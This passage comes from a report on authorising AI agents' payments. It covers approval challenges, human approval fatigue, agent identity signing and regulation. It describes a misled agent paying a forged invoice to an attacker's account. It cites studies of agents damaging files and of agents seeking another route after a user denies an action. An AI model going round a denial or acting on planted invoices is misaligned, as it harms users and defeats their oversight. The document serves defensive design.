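3. The agents pass the challenge, unchanged, back to Alice's expense app.
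4. The app checks the signature and can show her the details. If she wants to continue, it sends the challenge to the token service.
5. The token service decides who has to approve. This could be Alice, or a manager in the finance department.
6. After approval, it issues a token for this one payment, and the app gives the token to the payments agent.
7. The agent tries again. The payment service checks that the new token matches the challenge and makes the payment.

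The description now comes from the service that will move the money, so a misled agent can pass on the challenge or drop it, but can't describe a payment to account 2291 as a payment to Alice.

The approver still needs the right details. The draft's sample challenge is a request to approve £5,000 to "Example Ltd", without the receiving account. If Alice saw only a name, she would approve the forged hotel invoice, because it names the hotel where she stayed. A payment service could add the account number. Alice would then spot the theft of her own repayment, because she knows her own account number, but she wouldn't know what a new hotel's account number should be.

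The sample challenge expires after five minutes, so a job that needs approval at three in the morning will probably stop until someone is awake to approve it. An agent also has to announce in advance that it can relay challenges. If it doesn't, the payment service generally can't send one and must either refuse the payment or make it without approval. The proposal is an individual draft from June 2026, so few agents are likely to support it yet.

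### How often people approve without reading

None of this helps if Alice approves every request. In the largest study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

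Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even if people caught three times as many of these commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the software asked about each action as it came up, participants approved 96 of 238 actions that went too far, or about 40%. In the initial sample, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

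Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

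Clearer wording solves only part of this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a £950 payment looks ordinary unless the approver knows it is the fortieth that day.

Refusing a request may not stop the action either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a denial. Finding another route is useful if Alice objects only to one tool, but not if she objects to the payment.

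Reflexive approval also undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide, as Fisher and Galluzzo warn. A signed record that Alice approved account 2291 would make her look responsible, even if it was her sixtieth request of the afternoon and she approved it by reflex. An automated check isn't subject to fatigue, but its log shows only that software allowed the payment, not that Alice wanted it. It is probably best to ask her to approve only a few unusual payments, such as the first one to a new account.

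### Adoption and official guidance in late 2026

Few agents identified themselves verifiably at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 systems they studied that signed its web requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify the user behind the request.

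Seven of the 30 products published a stable name and range of network addresses that websites can check. Six made their traffic look like it came from a person using Chrome. These counts rely on public documents up to 31 December 2025, so they may miss undocumented signing and don't cover later releases. They also cover only products on sale, not systems that companies build for themselves.

The US government is still gathering advice. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations identify, authorise and audit agents, and how they could stop someone from later denying an agent's action, with comments due by 2 April. According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate solutions.

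NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, runs that work. In mid-November, its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and invited more, but the centre had not yet published a draft project description. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.) Fisher and Galluzzo recommend OAuth, SPIFFE and key-bound tokens. Companies can follow that advice now, but it has no deadline.

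The European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to record events automatically. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the deadline. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

The amended *Article 113* delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. An expense assistant like Alice's probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act doesn't require signed handoffs or delegation chains, so a company could meet its logging duty with records that don't show which agent acted for whom.
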